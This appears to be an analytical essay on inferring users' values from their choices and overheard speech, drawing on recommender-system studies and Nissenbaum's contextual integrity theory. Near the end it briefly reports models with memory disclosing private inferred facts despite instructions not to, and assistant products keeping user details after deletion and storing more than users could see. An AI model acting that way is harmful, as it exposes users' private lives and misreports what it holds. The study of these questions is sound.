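A model can also read all the evidence correctly and still infer the wrong value. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her options, and who all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that she wants a say in her treatment or that she likes family doctors. Both conclusions fit her choices, and they lead to different recommendations only when she needs another kind of specialist.

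Their benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, creates this ambiguity on purpose. A model reads about a user who repeatedly chooses between two AI tools. For example, the user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test then swaps the styles, so the tool that avoids harm uses informal language and the one that promotes justice uses formal language. The model's prediction of the user's next choice shows whether it attributes the earlier choices to the value or the style.

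Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time. Giving the models 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. In follow-up tests, telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a prediction based on style isn't illogical, and Ashkinaze and colleagues say that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. They also call the perfect overlap between value and style a worst case, because in real life the two don't always go together. The result with explicit instructions is harder to defend, because those models had been told what to look for. They did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, which suggests that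 they had trouble identifying the values on their own. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, so current models may do much better.

Something similar may have happened to one of Koo and colleagues' participants. His score for benevolence towards a close friend rose over time, and he linked the rise to the two of them becoming more formal. They showed closeness by teasing each other, and he said they would be better friends if they were "less benevolent". If he is right, the benevolence score was partly measuring politeness.

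This matters for comparing overheard talk with stated preferences because people are often blunter with friends than when asking for help. A model that scored politeness would rate the woman less benevolent on Thursday than on Sunday, even if she felt the same about her brother on both days.

### Recorded speech

No published study seems to have compared the values a model infers from recorded speech with the values the speakers state. The closest studies use recorded speech to infer habits and traits. Speech would also add its own problems. For example, reviewers found that Siri Recap confused who said what.

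For *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,000 hours of speech from 14 people who wore a smartwatch for seven to ten days. Unlike Apple's, their software had a 20-second sample of each wearer's voice, and the wearers later marked about 2.5% of the segments as misclassified. A language model then summarized patterns in each person's talk as rules with exceptions. One rule might be that someone tends to deflect when an authority figure challenges them, but not when a peer does.

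The researchers used these rules to predict what a wearer would do next in a conversation, such as agreeing or changing the subject. Another language model scored the predictions from 0 to 1. They averaged 0.60 with the rules and 0.46 with only the conversation so far. With a different participant's rules, the average fell back to 0.46, so the rules had captured something particular to each person.

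The recordings captured how people behave, which isn't always how they want to behave. When participants reviewed some of their own patterns, they picked out 114 that they wanted to change. One person held back ideas in front of a supervisor and ended up agreeing. Another kept getting frustrated with a mother who was confused and repeated herself, and was recorded asking, "Why do you keep doing that?" A model scoring that remark would probably lower the speaker's benevolence score, yet the participant wanted to respond with empathy. That wish is evidence that the participant cares about her, and it came out only because Samaradivakara and colleagues asked.

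*SensorPersona* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined speech with location, movement and other data collected from 20 people's phones for up to three months. It compared the resulting descriptions of the participants with ones they wrote about themselves. The descriptions cover habits such as watching prices or staying at home at weekends, so the comparison doesn't test inferences about values.

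Their method of updating descriptions would be risky if a company applied it to values. Each description has a weight equal to the number of episodes that support it, multiplied by e^(−t/30), where t is the number of days since the most recent episode. A description with ten supporting episodes starts at 10 and falls to about 1.4 after 60 days without new evidence. After long enough, the system deletes it. This works for a commute that has changed, but if the woman made up with her brother and stopped talking about him, the system would gradually discard its evidence that she cared about him.

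## What recommender systems show about inferred and stated wants

Recommender systems choose the next post, song or news article to show someone. Their designers have had to work out what people want for much longer than the designers of AI assistants have, and with far more data. Most social media feeds use engagement ranking, which orders content by how likely the user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. The companies that run these feeds therefore infer what users want mostly from what users do. Researchers have compared those inferences with what people say they want, in studies of hundreds or thousands of people.

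### When more engagement means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she is hoping he will move it somewhere else. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right. Like the well-meaning host, the company in the paper's model wants only to make its users happy, but all it can observe is how long they stay.

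The model divides a user into an impulsive part, system 1, and a reflective part, system 2, and treats system 2's preferences as the user's own, so its standard is in effect endorsement. Suppose the woman with the brother opens a social media app one evening. Until system 2 has had enough, each post is worth v̄ to it on average. Each post also takes time she could spend on something else, which would be worth W to her. After each post, system 2 wants another with probability q. Once system 2 has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her but still take time worth W.

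She may not leave at that point, because with probability p a post appeals to system 1, which moves on to the next one before system 2 can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". On average she sees 1/(1−q) posts that she wants and then p/(1−p) that she doesn't, so:

posts viewed = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Raising p increases the number of posts viewed and reduces the benefit. For example, let v̄ be 2 and W be 1:

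| Content | q | p | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

She goes from five posts to eight in both of the changed versions, so the company can't tell from the length of her visit whether she gained or lost. If it makes the original content even more moreish, she views ten posts when p reaches 5/6, and her benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the app isn't worth opening, so her use would rise steadily and then drop to zero.

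Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for a user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or take longer to give her what she came for, like a series of instructional videos when one short one would have done. If the engaging content is no more moreish but still keeps her longer, the extra posts must come from a higher q, which means she wants them. Each post must then be worth less to her, because otherwise she would be better off with the engaging content, and the other content would not be the best.

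Moreishness isn't always bad, because posts that grab attention may also be better. If v̄ rises with p in the example, as 2 + 0.8p, her benefit climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but is back at 5 when p reaches 0.75. A company would need evidence beyond the length of visits to know which side of the peak it was on. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after a visit, or checking whether visits are getting longer while fewer people come at all. The company could also insert a suggested break and see how many people leave.

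The model assumes that a user's system 2 is right about what is good for her, and Huckleberry Finn's case gives some reason to doubt that. But the model does show that a recommender system can misread a user's wants even when no one has a commercial motive to misread them.

### Predicting what people would ideally want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested the effects of optimizing a recommender for something other than clicks. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. Participants indicated how inclined they were to read each article now or save it for later, and rated how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers used these answers to train two sets of models, one to predict a person's actual wants and the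 other her ideal ones, for ten of the articles based on her reactions to the other 42.

The researchers then recruited 6,488 new people, who reacted to the 42 posts without stating any ideals. Each got one recommendation from the remaining ten articles, based on predicted actual wants, predicted ideal wants or chance. The two predictions often pointed to the same article, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people for whom they differed.

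| Outcome | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so these ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. The "ideal" models recommended personal finance tips more often, while the "actual" models recommended a paternity scandal more often. People also said they would pay slightly more for the "ideal" service and were more inclined to think the company had their interests at heart.

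Some of this may be social desirability bias, since few people would tell a researcher that reading about a paternity scandal improved their lives. People who feel better off after reading about pensions may also never open one. The researchers tested only one article per person, so they can't say whether readers would keep coming back for the finance tips. The difference in willingness to use the service again was small.

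The experiment is still useful here because the "ideal" models used the behaviour of the 6,488 people, who never stated what they would ideally read. The models had learned from other people's answers which reactions tend to go with which ideals. A system can therefore infer what someone wants without ignoring what she endorses, provided that somebody has asked enough people which wants they endorse to train it. A company that used the same reactions to train a model for clicks would have recommended the scandal.

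### Anger on Twitter and X

Two studies of real feeds suggest where engagement is a poor guide to what users want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The two sets were mixed together, and users answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

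The ranked tweets were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets usually vary, on which 0.2 is commonly called small and 0.5 medium). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24. Users still liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall, by 0.06, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what people said they wanted on most subjects, but a poor one on politics, which made them angry. What a user says in private about a difficult brother is probably a similarly poor guide to what the user wants.

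Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They compared the users' feeds with the users' values rather than with their wants for particular posts. Participants reported their own Schwartz values, and the researchers used a language model to score the values expressed in posts. They then correlated the ordering of values in participants' reports with the ordering in the posts, so a negative correlation means the two tended to run in opposite directions.

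Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. Among those posts, X's "For You" feed amplified values that ran slightly against the participants' own, at −0.15. The figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the study. Participants noticed the party difference but overestimated how well the feed suited their values.

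A negative figure doesn't show that the feed inferred each user's values wrongly. The feed promoted posts about obeying rules, public security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The comparison seems to use one set of amplification figures for everyone, and most people count caring for those close to them among their most important values. A feed that demoted caring posts for any reason would therefore conflict with most users' values, even if it had learned nothing about them individually.

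Users' stated values correlated with the posts they liked and reposted, at between 0.22 and 0.41, but showed almost no correlation with the posts they replied to, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but a version of the ranking formula that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they object to, the system learns that such posts get replies, and it shows users more of them.

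The researchers haven't tested that explanation causally, and the evidence for it is thin. Their data on participants' own engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies. Reposts may match questionnaire answers well partly because people care how they look to others when they repost and perhaps also when they fill in a questionnaire. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, which goes further than the paper, because likes and reposts showed the opposite.

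X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, supports part of this explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger), and that the company knew people who replied angrily were shown more of it. X then gave predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, X still used replies as evidence of what people wanted, but took account of who was replying to whom.

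A feed may also change the wants it is supposed to detect. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The feed had partly shaped the users' stated opinions, so those opinions weren't an independent check on it.

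### Stated preferences and echo chambers

Ranking by what people say they want also has a drawback, because it can filter out their political opponents. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets that each user had rated and built a third feed from the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Compared with Twitter's feed, it also contained less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards the other.

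The pool of tweets limits this finding, because Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of it. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. That greatly reduced hostility without showing users more of their own side, but it added a goal the users hadn't stated.

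Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found less sign of an echo chamber. Twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 arranged a news feed from 15 posts and kept it about as politically mixed as a feed ranked by engagement. But they were arranging it for an invented character, such as a young conservative, and the researchers had deliberately made the posts politically varied. People may include more opposing views in a feed for someone else than in their own.

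The study also can't show how common it is for people's behaviour to depart from their stated wants, because Kim and colleagues chose participants who showed such a gap and excluded four who didn't. To measure the gap, they gave people a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then asked them to divide ten coins among eight other posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. Anyone who engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none counted as having a gap, so one curious tap could be enough. The interviews are more useful for showing what a tap can lead to. One participant had once liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then got a flood of similar ones.

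Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which people see only content aligned with their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality". An assistant that followed its user's stated wishes about whom she hears from could have a similar effect. If she asked it to hide messages from relatives who annoy her and it obeyed, she might hear less and less from anyone who disagrees with her.

### Better ways of asking

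Stated preferences may perform badly partly because people don't describe them well. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like on Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose how their feed is ranked. Half then answered a language model's questions about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what the posts should be like. The other half got written advice to think about the same things and rewrote their descriptions alone. Everyone compared the feeds from their first and second descriptions.

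| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| After written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People who had the interview liked 56% of the posts in the second feed, compared with 50% in the first. Written advice made no reliable difference, so telling people what to consider doesn't seem to be enough. In the interview, people often mentioned something obvious that they had left out. One sports fan had asked for scores, injury reports and trade rumours, and got a feed that was mostly soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the fan named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

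The 29% who preferred the first feed often complained that the second was repetitive. Each answer in the interview could exclude more posts, which sometimes left too few good ones. A Star Wars fan got less Star Wars after the interview, apparently because the extra preferences diluted the main one. A user who tells her assistant about every exception she can think of could have the same trouble.

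The interview also lowered people's ratings of posts from their original feed, compared with the other group's ratings of theirs, possibly by making them clearer about what they wanted. That might be an improvement, but participants in the poster experiment by Wilson and colleagues regretted choices they had made after analysing their reasons. Popowski and colleagues collected their ratings in the same session, so they wouldn't have detected regret that came weeks later.

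A recommender system can also ask users about their values directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) built a feed with a slider for each of the 19 Schwartz values, from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The system multiplies each score by its slider setting, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. Suppose the woman sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5, and leaves the rest at 0. A post about a neighbour's kindness that scores 5 for caring and 0 for power gets a total of 5. A boast about a promotion that scores 1 for caring and 4 for power gets −1.

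In one experiment, 141 people saw their X feeds ranked by a value they had rated highly on a questionnaire, next to X's own ranking. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another, 250 people used sliders to adjust the ranking themselves. They recognised the result 73% of the time when they had moved one slider and about 62% when they had moved more. Both experiments measured whether people could recognise the new feed, but neither tested whether they would be happier with it.

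The most important finding for an assistant is that, among the 47 people who could adjust every slider, settings correlated with questionnaire scores at only 0.39 on average. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, since the controls were unfamiliar. But a person can also care deeply about something and not want to see it on her phone. A nurse who spends all day looking after people may want her feed to be silly. Even a perfectly accurate value profile could therefore be a weak guide to what someone wants from a particular service. For example, how much the woman valued family would not show an assistant how many reminders she wanted.

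### Users who steer the algorithm

All these comparisons assume that people act without thinking about who is watching. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption with 750 people and a music player built by the researchers. In the first session, participants listened as they normally would. Before the second, the researchers gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the player learned their tastes. People who heard that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who heard that it mainly used listening time.

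To check whether participants were simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted, Cen and colleagues told half of them that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study was about people's musical preferences. The two halves behaved differently on almost every measure, which suggests that many participants were trying to get better recommendations for themselves.

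Nearly half of the participants also reported changing how they use services in daily life to influence the recommendations they get. Some keep separate accounts for different moods or browse in private mode. Others ignore songs they like so that the service won't play too many similar ones. A company that assumed these listeners disliked the songs they skipped would be wrong, and observing them more closely wouldn't correct the error, because they skip songs to influence what the company recommends.

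When someone presses "like" to get more of the same, the like is closer to an instruction than to a revealed preference. It may be good evidence of what she wants recommended but poor evidence of what she enjoys. Once people know how a system learns, their behaviour becomes a way of communicating with it, but one that can convey very little. For example, a listener who skips a favourite song can't add that she would like to hear it about once a month.

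The woman with the watch could say exactly that. She also has more reason than a music listener to watch what she says, because a wrong inference about her brother would harm her more than a dull playlist would. But the music experiment doesn't show how often people would adjust their conversations. Monitoring everything one says over dinner is more tiring than pressing a button, and the friend would probably notice.

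### Clicks and talk

An assistant can misread an angry remark much as a feed misreads an angry reply, though perhaps in the opposite direction. Michael Bernstein, a co-author of the X study, told Stanford that people engage with posts sometimes because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, and that platforms treat all of it as a desire for more. An assistant that heard "I can't stand him" would be more likely to infer a desire for less. Neither inference accounts for why the person was angry. People rarely get worked up about relatives who don't matter to them, so the woman's remark may reflect both how much she cares about her brother and a wish for a week without him.

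Clicks give almost no indication of why people engage with a post. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, young people described engaging with posts out of curiosity, concern or disagreement, or to support someone. The platforms counted all of it as interest and showed them more. A girl who opens a post about self-harm because she is worried about a friend produces the same click as one looking for encouragement.

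If she talks about the post, she will often say which it was, because people explain themselves to friends, and friends ask when they don't. The woman's actual remark on Thursday gave no reason. If she had said "I can't stand him when he borrows money from Mum", an assistant would have had some grounds to think she objected to the borrowing and might still want to call him on his birthday. Hearing people's reasons is the biggest advantage of talk over clicks, but it is a limited one, because people can be wrong about their own reasons, as the studies of stockings and posters suggest, and speakers leave out reasons their listeners already know.

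The failure on X came from ignoring what users wrote as well as from having too little of their writing. An angry reply explains what the user objects to, yet the formula that Twitter published gave weight to the likelihood of a reply regardless of its content. A language model could read the replies and separate the arguments from the compliments. But an assistant could have the whole of Thursday's conversation and still make the same mistake if it considered only how often the brother came up or how strongly she spoke about him.

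Clicks also have some advantages over private speech. Each click is a choice, though one that takes little effort. The company knows which account a click came from, while a watch may attribute a friend's complaint to its wearer. Companies can also test their feeds for mistakes by showing two rankings to a million people each and comparing how many in each group still use the app a year later. An assistant has only one user to learn from, so if it wrongly drops a birthday reminder, it may never find out that she minded.

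The method that Khambatta and colleagues used for news might work for speech. Researchers could record volunteers, ask them which of their wants they endorse, and train a model to predict those answers from the recordings. The model might learn that people who complain about a relative and then pass on news of him usually want to stay in touch. It would do best with wants that many people share, such as drinking less or seeing more of their friends. Other people's answers would reveal much less about whether a particular woman wants to call her brother, because very few people have a relationship with him, whereas hundreds can rate the same ten articles.

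## Whether overheard talk may be used at all

Suppose the assistant correctly concludes from months of recorded conversations that the woman would be happier speaking to her brother less often, and she would agree if asked. It may still have been wrong to use those conversations. Similarly, a clinic receptionist who guesses a patient's illness from her appointments has no right to tell the patient's employer, even if the guess is correct.

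The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain cases like this. It holds that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. According to *the danger of contextual integrity*, this may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

### Contextual integrity

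In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum distinguishes privacy from secrecy. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, because medicine depends on patients doing so. If the doctor passes them on to her employer, that violates her privacy.

On this account, a privacy norm has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. Nissenbaum calls the terms the "transmission principle". Information might pass in confidence, for money, with consent or because a law requires it.

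Changing any one part can breach the norm. A security camera on a street, for example, takes away pedestrians' ability to see who is looking at them, though its owner may argue that it captures nothing private because pedestrians can already see each other. Nissenbaum cites two large surveys that she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people's judgments depended on all five parts. When a description leaves one out, people may interpret it in different ways.

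### The remark about the brother

Suppose the woman says "I can't stand him" again on Thursday evening, this time to her husband. The watch is on, and the assistant connected to it also drafts her messages to her brother.

| Part of the norm | As a remark to her husband | As input to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The woman's watch, which passes on what she said |
| Recipient | Her husband | Software that also writes to her brother, and perhaps the company that runs it |
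| Subject | Her brother, and her feelings about him | The same |
| Type of information | A complaint at the end of the day | Evidence of what she wants |
| Terms | In confidence, between people who can question each other | Automatic, under a company's privacy policy |

When an assistant uses what it overheard a woman tell her husband about her brother, only the subject stays the same. Her husband can ask what happened, allow for her mood and forget about it by the weekend, and she would be hurt if he repeated it to her brother. The assistant writes to her brother every other week. Even without quoting her, it would reveal some of what she said by sending him a cooler birthday text or none at all.

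Nissenbaum's colleague Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth part, how the recipient uses the information, and she says she is increasingly persuaded. It would help here because the same assistant could respond to the same remark by moving Friday's reminder to a calmer day or by deleting it, and the woman might accept one and resent the other.

### Whether the new flow serves the setting better

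Nissenbaum treats a breached norm as a reason for suspicion but not as conclusive, because a theory that rejected every new flow of information would also reject beneficial ones. She starts with a presumption in favour of the old norm, then compares it with the new practice on three grounds: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as autonomy, and the purposes of the setting. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers apply the theory inadequately to language models, calls this comparison crucial for judging disruptive technologies.

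Her most distinctive argument is about purposes. Patients who fear that their doctors will talk may lie to them or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. Medical confidentiality therefore serves the purposes of medicine as well as the patient's interests. The same reasoning can support sharing information against the patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to health officials.

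Spouses talk partly so that they can say things without consequences. The woman can complain about her brother, let her husband tease her about it and call her brother the next day in a better mood. If her complaint cancels the reminder, she has a reason to complain less, and her brother loses a call without knowing why. It is doubtful that she gains anything, because she may not have meant that she wanted less contact. Cancelling the reminder therefore fails the test.

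Some uses of overheard talk are easier to justify. Suppose a woman tells her husband that her brother starts his new job on Monday, and her assistant mentions the job in a good-luck text she has asked it to write. This helps with something she requested and does almost no harm to the marriage. A watch that heard her husband collapse and called an ambulance would also break the norm that talk at home stays at home, but hardly anyone would object.

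The presumption in favour of old norms is the weakest part of the theory. Nissenbaum grants that critics may call it naive, since some norms survive because they suit the powerful. The norm that family matters stay in the family, for example, has protected violent husbands. People also disagree about what a marriage is for, perhaps more than about medicine, so the test won't always produce an answer.

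### Inferences that outlast the recording

Deleting the audio doesn't delete the conclusions already drawn from it. Nissenbaum compares such conclusions to animals higher up a food chain, which live on what is below them. In one example, the American retailer Target used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers who accepted that Target knew what they had bought were shocked that it also knew who was pregnant.

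Nissenbaum argues that people should judge an inferred fact separately from the data behind it, by the norms for that kind of fact. Companies often assume instead that if they hold the original data legitimately, they may do as they like with anything they infer from it. She compares this to defending a fertiliser bomb on the ground that fertiliser is an ordinary farm product. By her reasoning, the inference "resents her brother" needs its own justification, even if the woman agreed to the transcription and her phone deleted the transcript a minute later.

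Software can also reach a sensitive conclusion that nobody stated. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, invented 288 histories in which several harmless conversations together revealed something private. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment, then a booking code, and later comes across a directory showing that the code belongs to a counselling programme. The researchers then gave a model an ordinary task that didn't require the private fact, and told it not to volunteer private information unnecessarily. With six memory systems, it disclosed the whole fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The model was small and the histories were designed to cause this problem, so the rates are weak evidence about products on sale. But the results show that screening each conversation for secrets isn't enough.

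Whether information has flowed is harder to tell if the inference never leaves the phone. Nissenbaum uses "flow" for information that passes from one party to another, and a phone that only stores a note resembles a diary. If nobody can read the note and no software acts on it, her theory gives little reason to object. But if an assistant uses the note when it writes to the brother, he becomes a recipient. Storing the note only on the phone protects the woman from the company, but the assistant could still send him an awkward text based on it.

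Deletion may not work fully either. In the summer of 2026, *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested what ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika retained of the invented personal details they were given. The memories users could view contained about 20% less than the products had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five products still disclosed some of the details.

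### The other people in the room

The woman chose to turn on the watch. Her husband, who does half the talking in their conversations, did not, and her brother isn't there. Tangermann points out that the watch can transcribe people whether or not they consent.

The two men have different grounds for complaint. The brother is only the subject of the remark, and people discuss absent relatives all the time without asking them, so his lack of consent doesn't breach a norm by itself. He might still object if a company kept a file on him. Her husband is also a sender. He speaks to her on terms he understands, and she can't change those terms for him by pressing a button. Her consent seems necessary but not sufficient for using what he says.

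The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 involved a similar gap. Facebook users who installed a personality quiz agreed to share their data, but the app also collected data about their friends, who hadn't agreed. Nissenbaum stresses that the outrage was also about who had received the data, a firm that worked on political campaigns, and not only about the missing consent.

A chime or a green light gives the husband notice, but it may not give him a real choice. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer notices can't fix privacy policies, because people can't understand all the relevant facts at the moment they choose. The husband would have to foresee what software might infer from a year of dinners. He would also have to keep refusing his wife, which is harder than declining a website's terms.

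Designers can reduce the problem by recording less. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research on wearable devices, reports that on some measures of privacy and social fear, people preferred a version of the MeMic speech recorder that recorded only when triggered by speech to one that recorded continuously. The survey treats negotiating with bystanders as a separate design problem. A stricter design could keep only the wearer's words, but this would make them easier to misread. If a wearer's husband asks about a neighbour and she answers "I can't stand him", an assistant with only her half of the conversation could easily infer that she meant her brother.

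### Whether a helpful use can wrong the user

The assistant can wrong the woman even if no advertiser sees her profile, the device discards everyone else's words and the assistant makes her life easier. Likewise, a husband who reads his wife's diary to choose a better birthday present wrongs her, even if she loves the present and never finds out, because he has taken away her decision about what he knows. The subtler harms from exposed data that Nissenbaum lists include losing control over boundaries and being less able to adjust one's relationships.

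A defender of the assistant could reply that the woman turned on the watch, whereas she never offered anyone the diary. This reply works for the uses she had in mind. If she turned on the watch to remember conversations and the assistant starts managing how often she sees her family, she has agreed to the listening but not to this use of it. If she understood this use and wanted it, it is hard to see what would still be wrong.

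### The example of a good friend

The strongest case for using overheard talk is that good friends do it. A man notices that his friend goes quiet when anyone mentions her job, and stops asking about it. He hears her tell someone on the phone that she can't afford a holiday, and suggests a cheap weekend away. A friend who acted only on explicit requests would be exhausting. Nissenbaum's theory is compatible with this, because she sees nothing inherently wrong with gathering information about people and denies that eavesdropping always violates their privacy.

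For *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues built a program that watches a user's screen, writes statements about the user and offers help based on them. It planned a cross-country move for one participant, partly from messages to a roommate. It had worked out the participant's budget, moving date and worries about the move. The five people who tried the program for five days rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. All five were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed the program if they hadn't had that connection.

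Friends also listen under conditions that an assistant lacks. The woman usually knows when a friend is listening, and she can see from his face whether he has taken a joke seriously. He tells her about his own life too. If he overhears a quarrel through a wall, he will probably act as though he hadn't. If he wrote to her brother on her behalf, she would expect him to leave out her complaints, and if he worked for a shop, she might be more careful around him. The example of the friend supports small kindnesses that she would recognise and could easily refuse, but it gives much less support to an assistant that quietly changes how often she speaks to her family.

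### Which uses people accept

In 2018, Noah Apthorpe and colleagues applied Nissenbaum's theory to smart homes. They asked 1,731 American adults to rate 3,840 combinations of device, information, recipient and terms. People were more accepting when the owner had consented, and less accepting when a company used the information for advertising or stored it indefinitely. These were quick ratings of imagined situations, mostly involving readings from devices such as door locks and sleep monitors.

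Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to rate inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The users loaded their histories into a tool that listed things a model might conclude about them. They rated 215 of these inferences in total. They chose about half themselves, and the tool picked the most sensitive of the rest.

Participants' comfort with the inferences averaged 4.0 out of 5, and they were more curious than upset, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They judged 166 of the inferences accurate but thought 23 of those weren't useful for the system to know. People can therefore object to a correct conclusion, even one drawn from what they themselves typed to the assistant.

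Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and how:

| Use of the inference | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company improves later conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers target ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

The woman's remark concerns a relationship, the category that participants guarded most closely. One participant wanted to keep everyone away from their "personal life or rants". Participants rated their comfort with inferences that seemed intrusive at 1.74 when the inferences were also surprising, and at 3.17 when they were expected. An inference from dinner-table talk would probably surprise people more than one from a chat, because they weren't speaking to the assistant at the table.

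That last step is a guess, since the study covered only typed chats. Its participants were mostly young Americans who knew a lot about AI. Each question also paired one recipient with one use, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to the recipient or the use. No one asked the relatives and colleagues who appeared in the chats for their views.

### Whether people hold back

If people censor themselves near a listening device, the device harms their conversation even when the assistant does nothing with what they say. Researchers call this self-censorship a chilling effect.

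The best-known evidence concerns government surveillance. Jonathon Penney (2016) counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence. Visits fell immediately, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Interest in the subjects may have been changing for other reasons, and readers who fear a security agency have more at stake than a woman whose assistant may drop a reminder.

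An experiment in Helsinki more closely resembled living with a listening device. Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues (2012) put cameras and microphones in ten volunteers' households for six months, and also logged how they used their computers, phones and televisions. Participants changed some habits to hide things from the sensors, but gradually got used to being monitored. The study had few participants, all willing to live under surveillance, and cameras may bother people for reasons that microphones don't.

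One of the five people who tried Shaikh and colleagues' program described a similar change. The participant wondered at first, "do I need to be careful what I say?", but stopped caring after a day. The program captured screens rather than speech, and this is one person's recollection.

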